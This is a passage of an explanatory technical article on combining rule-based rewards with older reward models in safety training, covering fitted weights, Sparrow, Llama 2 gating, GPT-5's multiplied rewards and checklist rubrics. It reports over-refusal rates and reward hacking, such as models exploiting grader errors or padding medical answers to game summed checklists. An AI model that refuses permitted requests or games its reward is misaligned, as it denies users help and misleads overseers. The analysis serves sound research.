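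Errors can also arise before grading, when an automatic classifier decides which type of response each prompt calls for. Human labels matched the classifier's on only 85 percent of the prompts it marked as deserving an answer. If the classifier is wrong, the rule term rewards the wrong type of response, the ranking check counts that as a success, and a larger weight reinforces the mistake.

### Fitted and hand-set weights

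To test whether fitting was worthwhile, Mu and colleagues also set the weights by hand. They gave ideal responses a weight of 1, acceptable responses with imperfect style 1/3, unacceptable and illogical responses −1/3, and disallowed responses −1. In a second run, they multiplied these weights by ten. Both runs used the same values for every type of prompt and left out the individual propositions.

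| Rule weights | Refusals in the ideal style | Free of disallowed content | Not over-refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set, unit size | 2.9% | 96.2% | 90.3% | 93.1 |
| Hand-set, ten times larger | 67.5% | 98.6% | 87.7% | 92.9 |
| Fitted | 76.7% | 94.5% | 93.7% | 94.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two middle columns, so it is high only when both are. The headings of those columns seem to be swapped in the paper's appendix. The order here matches the researchers' description of the results.

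With unit weights, the model produced little disallowed content but almost never refused in the ideal style. The rule term puts an ideal refusal 2 points above disallowed content, but only 2/3 of a point above a refusal with imperfect style. If the reward model's scores are in log-odds, the flawed refusal gets the higher total reward whenever annotators would prefer it to the ideal one more than about 66 percent of the time. Annotators who reward helpfulness may well like a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. A developer who looked only at F1 would have missed the style problem, which F1 doesn't measure.

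Multiplying the weights by ten widens the gap for imperfect style to 6.7 points, which few margins exceed, so style improved. But over-refusal rose from 9.7 to 12.3 percent. The researchers don't explain the increase, but it may have happened because larger weights prevent the reward model from correcting the grader's mistakes.

Suppose the grader assigns a harmless answer a 90 percent probability of being in the disallowed class and a 10 percent probability of being in the ideal class. With unit weights, the rule term is −0.8 for the answer and −0.33 for a refusal. If the reward model scores the answer 2 points higher than the refusal, the answer's total is still higher by about 1.5. With weights ten times larger, the rule terms are −8 and −3.3, and the refusal's total is higher by about 2.7.

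The fitted weights gave the best refusal style and the least over-refusal of the three, but also let through slightly more disallowed content. Their advantage in F1 is 1.0 to 1.2 points, and each F1 figure has a standard error of 0.8 or 0.9, so the experiment doesn't show that fitting improves the overall balance. Their 9-point lead in style over the larger hand-set weights is about three times its standard error, so it is much less likely to be noise.

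Another run, labeled "FixedOpt" in the appendix with no explanation of how its weights were chosen, had the best style, at 86.3 percent. It also had the lowest F1, 89.5, because it over-refused more than 16 percent of the time. Good refusal style is evidently easier to achieve if the model refuses too much.

### Results with a helpful-only reward model

For their main experiment, Mu and colleagues added the fitted rule terms to a reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons. They compared this combination with the helpfulness-only reward model and with a reward model also trained on human safety comparisons. Researchers on the team, who didn't know which model had written each response, then judged responses to 353 prompts, 70 of which called for a firm refusal.

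| Reward used in training | Free of disallowed content | Not over-refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only reward model | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Reward model with human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpful-only reward model plus rule terms | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule terms clearly did better than the human safety data on this measure, and the difference came entirely from over-refusal. The model trained on human data never produced disallowed content, but it refused 15 percent of the prompts it should have answered, including a request for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

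The gain over the helpful-only reward model is less certain, at 1.3 points with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, and few of the prompts called for a refusal. The rule terms made a larger difference on 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. The share of responses without disallowed content rose from 69 to 96 percent when measured with the researchers' own propositions, and from 86 to 95 percent when measured with Llama Guard 2, a separate safety classifier. Scores on four standard capability tests changed by at most 1.5 points.

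The helpful-only reward model gave no signal about safety. On average, the rule terms in these runs therefore only had to supply a missing preference, not overturn a preference for the wrong behavior, as in the painkiller example with equal old scores. The researchers' runs with an overcautious reward model and with one trained on outdated safety data come closer to a real conflict.

Even the helpful-only reward model affected how the trained model refused. After learning to imitate the ideal responses, a medium-sized model refused in the ideal style 56 percent of the time. Reinforcement learning against that reward model, with no rule terms, reduced this to zero. With the fitted rule terms added, the rate was 77 percent.

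The likely reason is that an ideal firm refusal is very short, while helpfulness comparisons tend to favor fuller replies. When asked how to make a bomb, the model trained without rule terms declined, explained its role and offered other help, but the rules called for one apologetic sentence. Even a reward model with no consistent preference among prepared responses can therefore steer training away from the behavior the rules describe. This also means that teaching the new behavior by example isn't enough if the model is then trained only on the old reward.

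### Responses outside the fitting data

The fit controls the ranking only for responses like those in its data, but the model in training can write anything. If we fit the weight in the earlier single-grade version of the painkiller example on just the careful answer and the refusal, the required lead gives w = 3, and the ranking check finds no errors. The answer totals 3 and the refusal 2. But the hedged response, which warns about liver damage without stating the dose, was not in the fitting data, and it scores highest, at 3.3.

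Adding the hedged response to the data, ranked below the answer, raises the required weight to 6.25. Hedging then falls from 47 percent of responses to about 12 percent. A developer therefore needs sample responses that the old reward model scores highly but that only partly follow the rules. Mu and colleagues sample faults at random, but only from the list they wrote. Sampling responses from the model during training and ranking them would reveal faults missing from that list.

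A similar gap can leave a new rule with no effect. The fitting program starts every weight at zero and changes a weight only if its feature differs between the responses in some pair. If none of the sample responses breaks the new rule, its weight stays at zero, however important the rule is. Developers who revise their rules therefore need new sample responses as well as new propositions.

The evaluation has a related weakness because its automatic measures of safety, over-refusal and style use the same propositions as the training reward. A model that learns to exploit a grader's mistake may therefore also score well in the test. The researchers acknowledge this risk, and they used different prompts for training and evaluation, replaced the weighted probabilities with yes-or-no judgments, and added human evaluation for the main models. The comparison of fitted and hand-set weights had no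 human evaluation, so its refusal-style figures depend on the grader alone. Some of the improvement from larger weights could come from the model learning what the grader accepts.

### Later work on choosing weights

Researchers have since developed other ways to weight explicit criteria. None of the four examples below uses an existing reward model's scores when calculating the weights, so they don't test whether fitted rules can overrule such a model.

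*From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the closest related work, fits a weighted sum of behavior scores to a set of rankings and uses that sum as the whole reward. The model being fine-tuned supplies both the scores and the rankings, so the weights capture preferences it already has. Many of the 329 criteria described behavior that rarely or never arose in the experiments, which left little information for estimating their weights. A new rule has the same problem when no sample response breaks it.

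*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) computes rewards without fitting weights. It either gives each criterion a weight in advance and normalizes the total, or gives the whole list to a language model that returns one overall score. The second option saves a developer from tuning the weights but makes it harder to see how much each criterion contributed.

Choosing rules carefully can also help, even without fitting weights. In one experiment, *ENCORE* (2025) selected five safety rules by the entropy of their ratings, a measure of how spread out the ratings are, and weighted the rules equally. The resulting reward model scored 87.3 on a safety benchmark, compared with 84.3 when the five rules were picked at random.

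For coding agents, *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) chooses the weights that best reproduce the order of the agents' actual results. During fitting, it perturbs the judge's scores and favors weights that still give the right order. This precaution might also help Mu and colleagues' fit, which treats the grader's probabilities as accurate, especially when large weights are needed to overrule a strongly opposed reward model.

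## A test with outdated safety data

One of the smaller experiments by Mu and colleagues comes closest to testing an old reward model under new rules. They trained a reward model partly on outdated safety comparisons, then trained a language model against it twice, once with rule terms and once without. With the rule terms, the share of firm refusals in the ideal style rose from 0 to 75 percent, and F1, the combined measure of safety and willingness to answer, rose from 87.7 to 94.2.

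### The two runs

Both runs started from the same model, which had been trained to imitate ordinary helpful conversations and old safety demonstrations. They also used the same training prompts and the same reward model, which had been trained on helpfulness comparisons and the old safety comparisons. Only the rule terms differed, so the gap between the runs is due to those terms, apart from chance variation.

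| Stage of training | Refusals in the ideal style | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating the demonstrations | 6.7% | 90.7 |
| After further training on the old reward model alone | 0.0% | 87.7 |
| After further training on the old reward model plus rule terms | 75.2% | 94.2 |

The last two F1 figures have standard errors of 1.2 and 0.8, so the 6.5-point gap is unlikely to be noise. Because results after reinforcement learning vary a lot, the researchers averaged five checkpoints from late in training. Checkpoints from the same run don't measure how much the results would change if the whole run were repeated.

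The old reward model removed what little ideal style the starting model had, so it did oppose the new rules on refusal style. But the old safety comparisons may not be the cause. The reward model trained only on helpfulness also reduced ideal style to zero, and the old reward model had learned from the same helpfulness comparisons. The table does show that the old safety comparisons failed to counteract that tendency. A later run shows that current safety comparisons did counteract it.

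The paper doesn't report which rules had changed since annotators made the old comparisons, or how many old comparisons there were, so readers can't tell from it how many pairs of responses were in conflict or how large the opposing margins were.

### A problem with two columns

The paper's appendix also lists the two percentages used to calculate F1, one for safety and one for over-refusal. As with the hand-set weights, the column headings seem to be swapped for most runs.

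This is clearest for the reward model trained on current human safety data. Mu and colleagues write that adding rule terms to it reduced over-refusals by 16 percent, but the column that rose by 16 points, from 75.3 to 91.7, is labeled as safety. They also write that training on the helpful-only reward model made the language model safer than it was at the start, but under the printed headings, its safety fell from 97.3 to 95.6 percent.

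The rows for the outdated data are different. According to the text, the model trained on the old reward model alone had a high over-refusal rate, and the rule terms improved safety and cut over-refusals by 10 percent. This agrees with the headings as printed. If the headings are exchanged in these rows too, the old reward model had the opposite fault:

| Reading of the old-data rows | Over-refusal, without and with rule terms | Disallowed content, without and with rule terms |
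|---|---|---|
| Headings as printed | 19.9% → 9.2% | 3.2% → 2.1% |
| Headings exchanged | 3.2% → 2.1% | 19.9% → 9.2% |

If the printed reading is right, the old reward model was too cautious, as one might expect after a developer loosens its rules. If the other reading is right, it was too permissive, much like a reward model with no safety data.

Each explanation has some support. A mistake in the headings would normally affect every row, which favors swapping them throughout. The introduction also mentions reward models that sometimes prefer unsafe outputs, though this could refer to the helpful-only one. But the researchers knew their own runs and describe this one as over-refusing, so they may have entered its figures in a different order from the rest. The version that Mu and colleagues published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, doesn't help, because it has the same numbers,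 headings and claim.

F1 weights the two percentages equally, so swapping them doesn't change it, and refusal style has its own column. Those two measures can support the case for the rule terms on their own. On both readings, the weaker percentage also rose by about 11 points, while the stronger one rose by 1, which is within the margin of error. The rule terms corrected the old reward model's main fault without making the model worse in the other direction.

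### Three reward models with the same rules

The researchers also added rule terms to the helpful-only reward model and to the one trained on current human safety data. The latter is the version they made after correcting the lopsided data that had led an earlier model to refuse everything. Each row below compares two runs with the same reward model, demonstrations and prompts:

| Safety comparisons behind the reward model | F1 without rule terms | F1 with rule terms | Ideal style without | Ideal style with |
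|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.1 | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Outdated | 87.7 | 94.2 | 0.0% | 75.2% |
| Current | 85.7 | 93.9 | 93.8% | 83.5% |

Without rule terms, the F1 scores span 6.6 points. With them, the scores span 0.3 points, which is less than the standard error of 0.8 on each score. The models that scored lowest without rule terms gained the most from them. The fitted rule terms therefore removed most of the difference between reward models with outdated, current and no safety data on the behavior that the rules measure.

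How surprising this is depends on whether the researchers refitted the weights for each reward model. They list the reward model to be used in reinforcement learning among the inputs to the fit, which implies that they did, but they don't mention refitting when describing these runs.

If the weights were refit, the near-equality is expected, because the fitting aims to give better responses the same lead whatever the reward model prefers. The result still shows that about 20 weights for each type of response, shared across thousands of prompts, were enough to offset a real reward model's preferences, even though its margins presumably varied.

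If they instead reused the weights fitted to the helpful-only reward model, the old reward model's opposing margins must have been small. In the painkiller example, weights fitted when the old scores were equal put the careful answer 1 point ahead. If the old 2-point margin for the refusal were restored, the same weights would leave the refusal 1 point ahead.

OpenAI says that developers can update the rules quickly as guidelines change, without extensive retraining. The runs with old data support part of this claim. The researchers got good results without collecting new comparisons or replacing the reward model, but they still had to train the language model on the new reward with reinforcement learning.

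#### What equal F1 scores conceal

Models with the same F1 can behave differently. With rule terms added to the helpful-only reward model, the two percentages that F1 combines are 94.5 and 93.7, less than a point apart. With the outdated reward model they are 90.8 and 97.9, and the lower one is the measure that was also low without the rule terms. The same is true of the reward model with current safety data, at 96.2 and 91.7. Rule terms reduced each reward model's bias, but some of it remained in the trained model.

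The language model trained on the reward model with current safety data and no rule terms refused in the ideal style 93.8 percent of the time, more than in any run that used rule terms. The annotators had instructions to give short, plain refusals the top rating and to mark down wordy ones, so this reward model already scored style in line with the rules.

Adding the rule terms lowered ideal style by 10 points while sharply reducing over-refusal. The researchers don't explain the drop. It may reflect the same pattern as in their hand-set and "FixedOpt" runs, where good refusal style accompanied over-refusal. Developers who add rules to fix one fault should also check the behavior the reward model already got right.

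#### The influence of the starting model

The choice of starting model hardly affected the final refusal style. The model trained on old demonstrations began with 6.7 percent of its refusals in the ideal style, and the one trained on demonstrations of the new rules began with 56.2 percent. After training with rule terms, they reached 75.2 and 76.7 percent.

If the ideal refusal had the same lead in both runs, the formula in the worked example would suggest that the 18-fold difference in starting odds should persist, which doesn't match this result. Either the rule terms gave the ideal style a larger lead in the old-data run, or the KL penalty was weak enough that starting habits had little effect. In the second case, the remaining quarter of refusals would mostly come from prompts where a different kind of refusal still earned the higher total reward.

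Some examples of the new style do seem to help, though, since the model that skipped them reached only 62 percent.

### Training with less preference data, or none

If fitted rules can offset a poor reward model, the reward model may be unnecessary on the prompts that the rules cover. When Mu and colleagues dropped the helpful-only reward model's score on those prompts, F1 fell from 94.1 to 92.7 and ideal style fell from 76.7 to 74.4 percent. Over-refusal rose slightly, from 6.3 to 8.7 percent, if the headings are swapped in these rows, as the text suggests. None of these differences is much larger than its standard error.

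The reward model therefore had little effect on the measured behavior on those prompts, except perhaps to discourage refusals slightly. This run used the helpful-only reward model and demonstrations of the new rules, so it isn't a direct test of removing an outdated reward model. Still, the outdated reward model with rule terms scored 94.2, no worse than rules alone on safety prompts. On these measures, keeping the outdated model did no apparent harm once the rule terms were added.

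A developer could also collect a small number of new comparisons instead of writing rules. To estimate how well this works, the researchers cut the current human safety data to 518 responses, the number they had labeled by hand for the rule grader. They kept the full set of training prompts and used no rule terms. The resulting model had an F1 of 81.5 and refused in the ideal style 1.2 percent of the time. Even the outdated safety data gave a higher F1 of 87.7.

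On one of the two measures, safety and over-refusal, this run scored 71.5%, compared with 93.7% for the main rule-based run. On the other, the two runs scored about the same. The researchers call this run slightly worse on both, which understates the gap. They suspect that so few comparisons can't teach a reward model where refusals should stop. They treat the comparison between the runs as only a rough guide, because different people labeled the two sets. It still suggests that a few hundred labels are more useful for checking a grader than for training a reward model.

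The mix of training prompts matters as well as the reward. When the researchers increased the share of safety-relevant prompts, refusal style improved most, safety also improved, and over-refusal rose slightly. Changing the ratio of prompts that call for a firm refusal to harmless ones involved a tradeoff between improving safety and avoiding over-refusal.

Soft refusals, the gentler kind meant for users at risk of self-harm, were poor at first. The training set had only about a quarter as many prompts calling for soft refusals as harmless prompts. Adding enough of these prompts to roughly match the number of harmless ones improved the style of soft refusals without affecting the other safety measures. A revised rule can have a well-fitted weight and still change little if the prompts it applies to are rare in training.

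### Behavior the test did not measure

The over-refusal measure counts every response to a harmless prompt as a success unless it is a refusal, so the hedged response in the painkiller example would pass. If the old reward model and the new rules produced compromises like this one, the reported scores would not show them. The researchers could have counted half-answers, because the grader judges whether a response answers completely, but the paper gives no such figure for the old-data runs.

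The scores also don't measure the qualities that would lead a developer to keep an old reward model, such as clear writing. Mu and colleagues ran human evaluations, public safety tests and general capability tests on their three main large models, but for the old-data runs they report only automated measures that rely on the rule grader.

The models trained in these comparisons were medium-sized, with about 0.5 percent of the training compute of the largest model, which was comparable in size to GPT-4. The reward models and the grader were full-sized. In the runs with current human safety data and no rule terms, the medium model refused about 25 percent of harmless prompts and the large one 16 percent. An outdated reward model might also have less effect on a larger model, but the researchers didn't test this.

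The old demonstrations also make it harder to tell how much the old reward model contributed to the final behavior, though they don't affect the comparison with and without rule terms, because both runs used them. Two more runs would help separate the effects of the demonstrations and the reward model. One would combine the old reward model with new demonstrations and the rule terms. The other would keep the old demonstrations and the rule terms but drop the reward model's score on safety prompts.

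Many research groups could carry out such runs. Mu and colleagues estimate that training an open model with 8 billion parameters through all the steps would take at most five days on 16 graphics processors.

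## Adding, gating and multiplying rewards in Sparrow, Llama 2 and later systems

Mu and colleagues added fitted rule terms to the reward model's score. Other developers have used one score for some responses and a different score for the rest, multiplied two scores, or used the reward model to rank responses only within classes assigned by a checker. These formulas can rank different responses highest, even when they start from the same scores.

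For the painkiller question, the legacy reward model gives the refusal the higher score, while the revised rules favor the careful answer. The hedged response warns about liver damage without stating the dose, and its combined score shows whether a formula favors a compromise.

| Response | Old score | Old score as a probability | Rule grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Hedged response | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.6 |
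| Careful answer | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

The middle column is σ(old score), the predicted chance that annotators would prefer the response over one that scores 0. Some of the formulas use it because they only work with numbers between 0 and 1.

### Adding normalized scores

A weighted sum is the most common way to combine rewards. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) uses it as the basic formula for turning a list of criteria into a reward, though its table of methods also includes products of step scores and learned combinations.

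DeepMind trained Sparrow, a question-answering dialogue system, with a reinforcement learning reward that added a preference score to an average score for following rules, each normalized separately. According to *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), the developers wrote their requirements for good dialogue as rules in ordinary language and asked raters about each rule separately.

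Normalizing a set of scores usually means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. This fixes one problem with the plain sum, since tripling all the old scores no longer changes the result. But if the refusal and the careful answer are the only two responses, each normalized signal gives +1 to the one it scored higher and −1 to the other. Both responses then total 0, no matter how much higher the old reward model scored the refusal.

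The hedged response breaks the tie. Normalized over all three responses, the totals are −0.32 for the refusal, 0.55 for the hedged response and −0.24 for the careful answer. A real system would calculate the averages over many prompts, but an equal-weight sum would still favor responses that do fairly well on both signals.

Normalization also sets the relative weight of the two signals based on how much each one varies, regardless of how serious a violation is. Suppose a rule scores 1 when a response follows it and 0 when it doesn't. If half of all responses break the rule, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a violation lowers the normalized score by 2 points. If one response in a hundred breaks it, the standard deviation is about 0.1, and a violation lowers the score by about 10 points.

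Averaging the rule scores also lets a response break an important rule with little penalty. With 20 rules, a response that breaks one and follows the rest still gets 95 percent of the available rule score.

Sparrow also used the two signals to choose among candidate replies to users, but for this step DeepMind multiplied them. With the painkiller scores, the normalized sum would train the model toward hedging, while the product would select the careful answer, by 0.50 to 0.49, if the model had produced one. People who tried to make the finished system break its rules succeeded 8 percent of the time, but that figure doesn't isolate the effect of adding rule scores during training.

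### Choosing one score for each response

Meta used a gate for its 2023 chat model, Llama 2-Chat, so that only one score counted for each response. It had trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because a single model can struggle to learn both. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the condition for choosing between them:

reward = safety score, if the prompt is tagged or the safety score is below 0.15; otherwise, helpfulness score.

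The tag marks prompts that might elicit unsafe responses. Both scores run from 0 to 1. After choosing one, Meta converted it back to log-odds and normalized it to stabilize training and balance the reward against the KL penalty.

This formula can be applied to the painkiller example by using the rule grade as the safety score and the old reward model's probability as the helpfulness score. If the prompt is tagged, only the rule grade counts, and the careful answer wins. If it isn't tagged, the refusal still gets 0 because its rule grade is below the threshold. The other two responses pass the threshold, so the old reward model decides between them, and the hedged response wins instead of the careful answer, by 0.82 to 0.50.

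The threshold can't make up for many missing tags. On Meta's safety test set, 89 percent of the responses that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55 percent of the unsafe responses scored that low. On an untagged prompt, any unsafe response above the threshold would be rewarded for helpfulness alone.

Tagging too many prompts also has a cost, because each reward model is better at its own subject. These are their accuracies on pairs where annotators considered one response significantly better:

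| Test comparisons | Safety reward model | Helpfulness reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 94.3% | 89.9% |
| Helpfulness | 64.6% | 80.7% |

Using the safety model on a helpfulness comparison lowers accuracy by 16 points, while using the helpfulness model on a safety comparison lowers it by only 4. Errors about safety may do more harm, though.

The gate can also rank two responses wrongly when one gets its safety score as its reward and the other gets its helpfulness score. Suppose an untagged prompt has one unsafe response with a safety score of 0.10 and one safe but useless response with a helpfulness score of 0.05. The unsafe response gets the higher reward. The two scores come from different reward models, but the formula treats them as being on the same scale.

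Both of Meta's reward models learned from human comparisons, so either could become outdated. If the safety rules changed but the safety model wasn't retrained, the gate would use only the outdated model's score for responses to every tagged prompt.

Meta collected more than a million comparisons in weekly batches and retrained its reward models as the data came in. Before each new round of tuning, it gathered comparisons of responses from the latest versions of the chat model, because a reward model can quickly lose accuracy as the chat model's responses change. An old reward model may therefore reflect outdated rules and also have been trained on outdated responses.

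As a check, the researchers also scored responses with a more general reward model trained on public data. They saw no sign that the chat model was exploiting weaknesses in their own reward models, and suggested that the repeated updates might be the reason.

Before training its safety reward model, Meta dealt with one kind of conflict by leaving out comparisons in which annotators had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one.

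### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed both the rules and how it combined rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the earlier rules on illicit behavior as a nearly binary judgment about the prompt. The model was to refuse if a request sought or closely resembled advice on wrongdoing.

That made its behavior depend heavily on wording. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 gave detailed figures for igniting a pyrotechnic compound when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused when a user asked for the same information with "tell me how to".

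Under the new rules, whether a response is allowed depends on whether its content would make a harmful act materially easier, for example by giving step-by-step guidance or help with troubleshooting. A broad overview of car thieves' well-known methods is allowed, but a detailed plan isn't. The model must still refuse if the user clearly states an intent to cause harm.

In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the response's helpfulness h and another its safety s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

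reward = h × s.

A response that fully complies with the rules has an s of 1, a severe violation has an s of 0, and borderline violations fall between them.

Adding the scores would give a detailed but dangerous answer with h = 1 and s = 0 a total of 1, the same as a safe but useless refusal with h = 0 and s = 1. Any extra weight on helpfulness would put the dangerous answer ahead. Multiplying them gives the dangerous answer 0, however helpful it is.

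But the useless refusal also gets 0, so it ties with the dangerous answer. OpenAI's helpfulness score reduces this problem because it also counts indirect help, such as explaining a refusal clearly or suggesting a safe alternative. If that help raises a refusal's h to 0.3, its reward is 0.3, which is higher than the dangerous answer's 0.

Near zero, the product also shrinks differences that could be useful in training. If two responses have h = 0.9, but one has s = 0.02 and the other has s = 0.05, the second is less dangerous, but its reward is only 0.027 higher. Adding the logarithms of the scores, as Wang and colleagues did with their transformed rewards, would give a difference of 0.92. Similarly, when h is close to 0, making a response safer barely changes its reward.

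When neither score is zero, a higher score on one quality can still compensate for a lower score on the other. A fully helpful response with a mild violation (h = 1, s = 0.7) gets a reward of 0.7, while a fully compliant but less helpful response (h = 0.6, s = 1) gets only 0.6. How strictly the model follows the rules therefore depends on how low the safety model scores borderline violations.

As with Wang and colleagues' transformed scores, the product rules out the refusal in the painkiller example but barely separates the other two responses.

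#### Results of the change

Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their safety training and tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four responses to each prompt. The model trained with the new method was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear and the information could be used for good or harm. The two models were about equally safe on benign and malicious prompts overall, though the new one did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit behavior.

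Among safe responses, helpfulness rose a little on benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than 1 point on malicious ones, on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of the gain on malicious prompts comes from how the scale works, since a bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with concrete alternatives can score up to 3.

Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's rules, also favored the new method. They compared responses to 2,000 prompts on illicit topics:

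| Comparison | Judged safe, refusal training | Judged safe, new method | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | 87% | 90% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking | 85% | 90% | 32% | 56% |

The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking is less informative about the method, because the models also differ in their architecture and other training.

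When the new models produced unsafe responses, the harm tended to be less severe. On 620 prompts about biological risks, 14.7 percent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. The matched models were equally safe on these prompts, and the new one scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

OpenAI replaced its old refusal signal rather than multiplying the new reward by it. In the matched experiment, one model was trained with refusal-based objectives and the other with their replacements. The demonstrations also changed. The old ones taught the model to comply or refuse, while the new ones taught it to choose among a full answer, a restricted answer and a refusal with alternatives. The results therefore support replacing an outdated signal, but they don't show how well multiplying rewards would work if the old signal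 stayed in place, or how much of the gain came from multiplying.

Some developers may want to keep the old line between refusing and answering. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps that line and tries to make the refusals more explanatory and constructive.

### Letting the reward model rank within a class

A developer can also use the rules to sort responses into classes and the reward model only to rank responses within each class. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) did this for mathematics, where an automatic checker compares a model's final answer with the correct one. The paper reports that simply blending the checker's result with a reward model's score often made training unstable.

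Their method takes several responses to the same problem and separates those that pass the checker from those that fail. Within each class, it finds where a response's score r lies between the lowest and highest scores:

position = (r − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

It then assigns

- −α + 2α × position to a response that fails
- 1 − β + 2β × position to a response that passes

The β in this formula sets a range of rewards and is unrelated to the KL penalty. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero when all the scores in a class are equal. With α and β both at 0.05, failing responses get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05. As long as α and β add to less than 1, no failing response can get a higher reward than a passing one.

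In the painkiller example, suppose the rule requires the response to state the limit. The refusal and the hedged response both fail. The refusal gets 0.05 because its old score is higher, and the hedged response gets −0.05. Only the careful answer passes, so it ranks lowest among the passing responses, but it still gets 0.95.

This removes the need to choose a weight large enough to overcome the old margin. The refusal could have an old score of 200 and still get a final reward of 0.05. The reward model still affects quality, because if two answers both state the limit, the one it scores higher gets more reward.

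#### What the method achieved in mathematics

Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems whose answers the checker could easily verify. Combining the signals this way gave better results than using either one alone:

| Training reward | Score on easily checked problems | Score on problems that are hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Checker alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
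| Reward model within the checker's classes | 62.0 | 66.3 |

Training on problems that were hard to check produced smaller gains over the better single signal, about 2 points on each test. With a weaker starting model, the gains ranged from 2 to 6 points. The full method also gave more weight to problems where the reward model's scores varied widely. Without this weighting, the score on easily checked problems fell to 60.8, still higher than with either signal alone.

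The two signals often disagreed, mostly because of errors. In a separate test on hard-to-check problems, the reward model gave 46 percent of wrong answers a score of at least 1. The best rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but missed about a third of the correct ones. Both signals were meant to reward correct mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a reward model consistently gives higher scores to behavior the rules forbid.

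Tao and colleagues found that using the reward model to rank failing responses helped more than using it to rank successful ones. On hard-to-check problems, ranking the failures raised the score from 62.2 to 68.4. In mathematics, a reward model can identify partly correct work, or a correct answer that the checker rejected.

An outdated reward model may rank failures in the wrong order. In the painkiller example, it ranks the refusal above the hedged response, even though the hedged response is closer to what the rules require. If the starting model gives the careful answer 10 percent of the time, 43 percent of batches of eight responses contain no careful answer. In those batches, the only signal comes from the old reward model, which rewards refusing.

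A developer could avoid this by giving all failing responses the same reward and using the old scores only for those that pass. The model would then learn nothing from batches where every response fails, so it would need some examples of the new behavior before reinforcement learning.

### Deciding whether a response passes

The method also depends on the grader judging responses correctly. If the grader passes the hedged response, that response joins the careful answer in the upper class. The old reward model scores the hedged response higher, so it gets 1.05 and the careful answer gets 0.95. The old reward model can no longer make a refusal win, but it can still favor a response that barely meets the rule.

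Most behavior rules contain several criteria, and the developer has to decide how to combine them, whereas a checker can simply compare a final number with the correct one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the usual method, adding the scores for each criterion, on medical questions. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on checklists and scored it on two sets of criteria, coverage and appropriateness. The coverage criteria were detailed checklists of the same kind as in training. The appropriateness criteria were written by physicians and held out from training, and included whether the response clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. A language model graded both.

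| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same sum, with responses 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the reply shouldn't bury the advice to see a doctor in a long text.

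This happens because each item on the checklist earns points separately, so a model can miss the most important decision and make up the points with easier advice. The researchers tested this before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing an answer without changing its meaning changed the reward by about 1 point, so the loss from deleting the key recommendation was no bigger than ordinary noise.

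Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A response got credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it, so including an easy item earned nothing unless the response also included the harder ones. With grouping, naming an extra item lowered the reward by 0.3 points.

In the full method, called protocol-level rubrics, a language model also rewrites each group as a single description with a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained with this version gave a reply about the baby's fever that was half as long and met both of the physicians' criteria.

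Judging related criteria together may matter more than strictly requiring the model to meet every one. Giving partial credit within each rewritten group of criteria scored 36.3 for appropriateness, about the same as all-or-nothing credit. Giving one overall score for the original checklist also did as well as the full method. None of these rewards returned the model to its untrained level, partly because it could still raise its reward by adding material for other groups.

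Putting all the criteria into a single all-or-nothing group gave an appropriateness score of 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5. Like multiplying rewards, an all-or-nothing test gives zero to a response that fails one criterion and to a response that fails all of them. About two-thirds of the batches of responses had identical rewards, so the training algorithm could learn nothing from them.

The effect of summing also depends on the subject. Appropriateness fell by 11 points in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in creative writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3 points, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups. The researchers think that graders have difficulty judging criteria that require long derivations when those criteria are simply joined together.

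These experiments did not use a separate reward model trained on preferences. In a hybrid reward, the developer would also have to limit how much the old score could contribute, because a high old score could otherwise offset a failed group.

Grouping helps only if the right criteria share a group. Suppose the painkiller checklist has five equal items and the hedged response meets three of them. If those three form one group and the dose limit is in another, the hedged response still scores 0.6. If every group includes an item the response misses, it scores 0.

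### How the formulas respond to a change of scale

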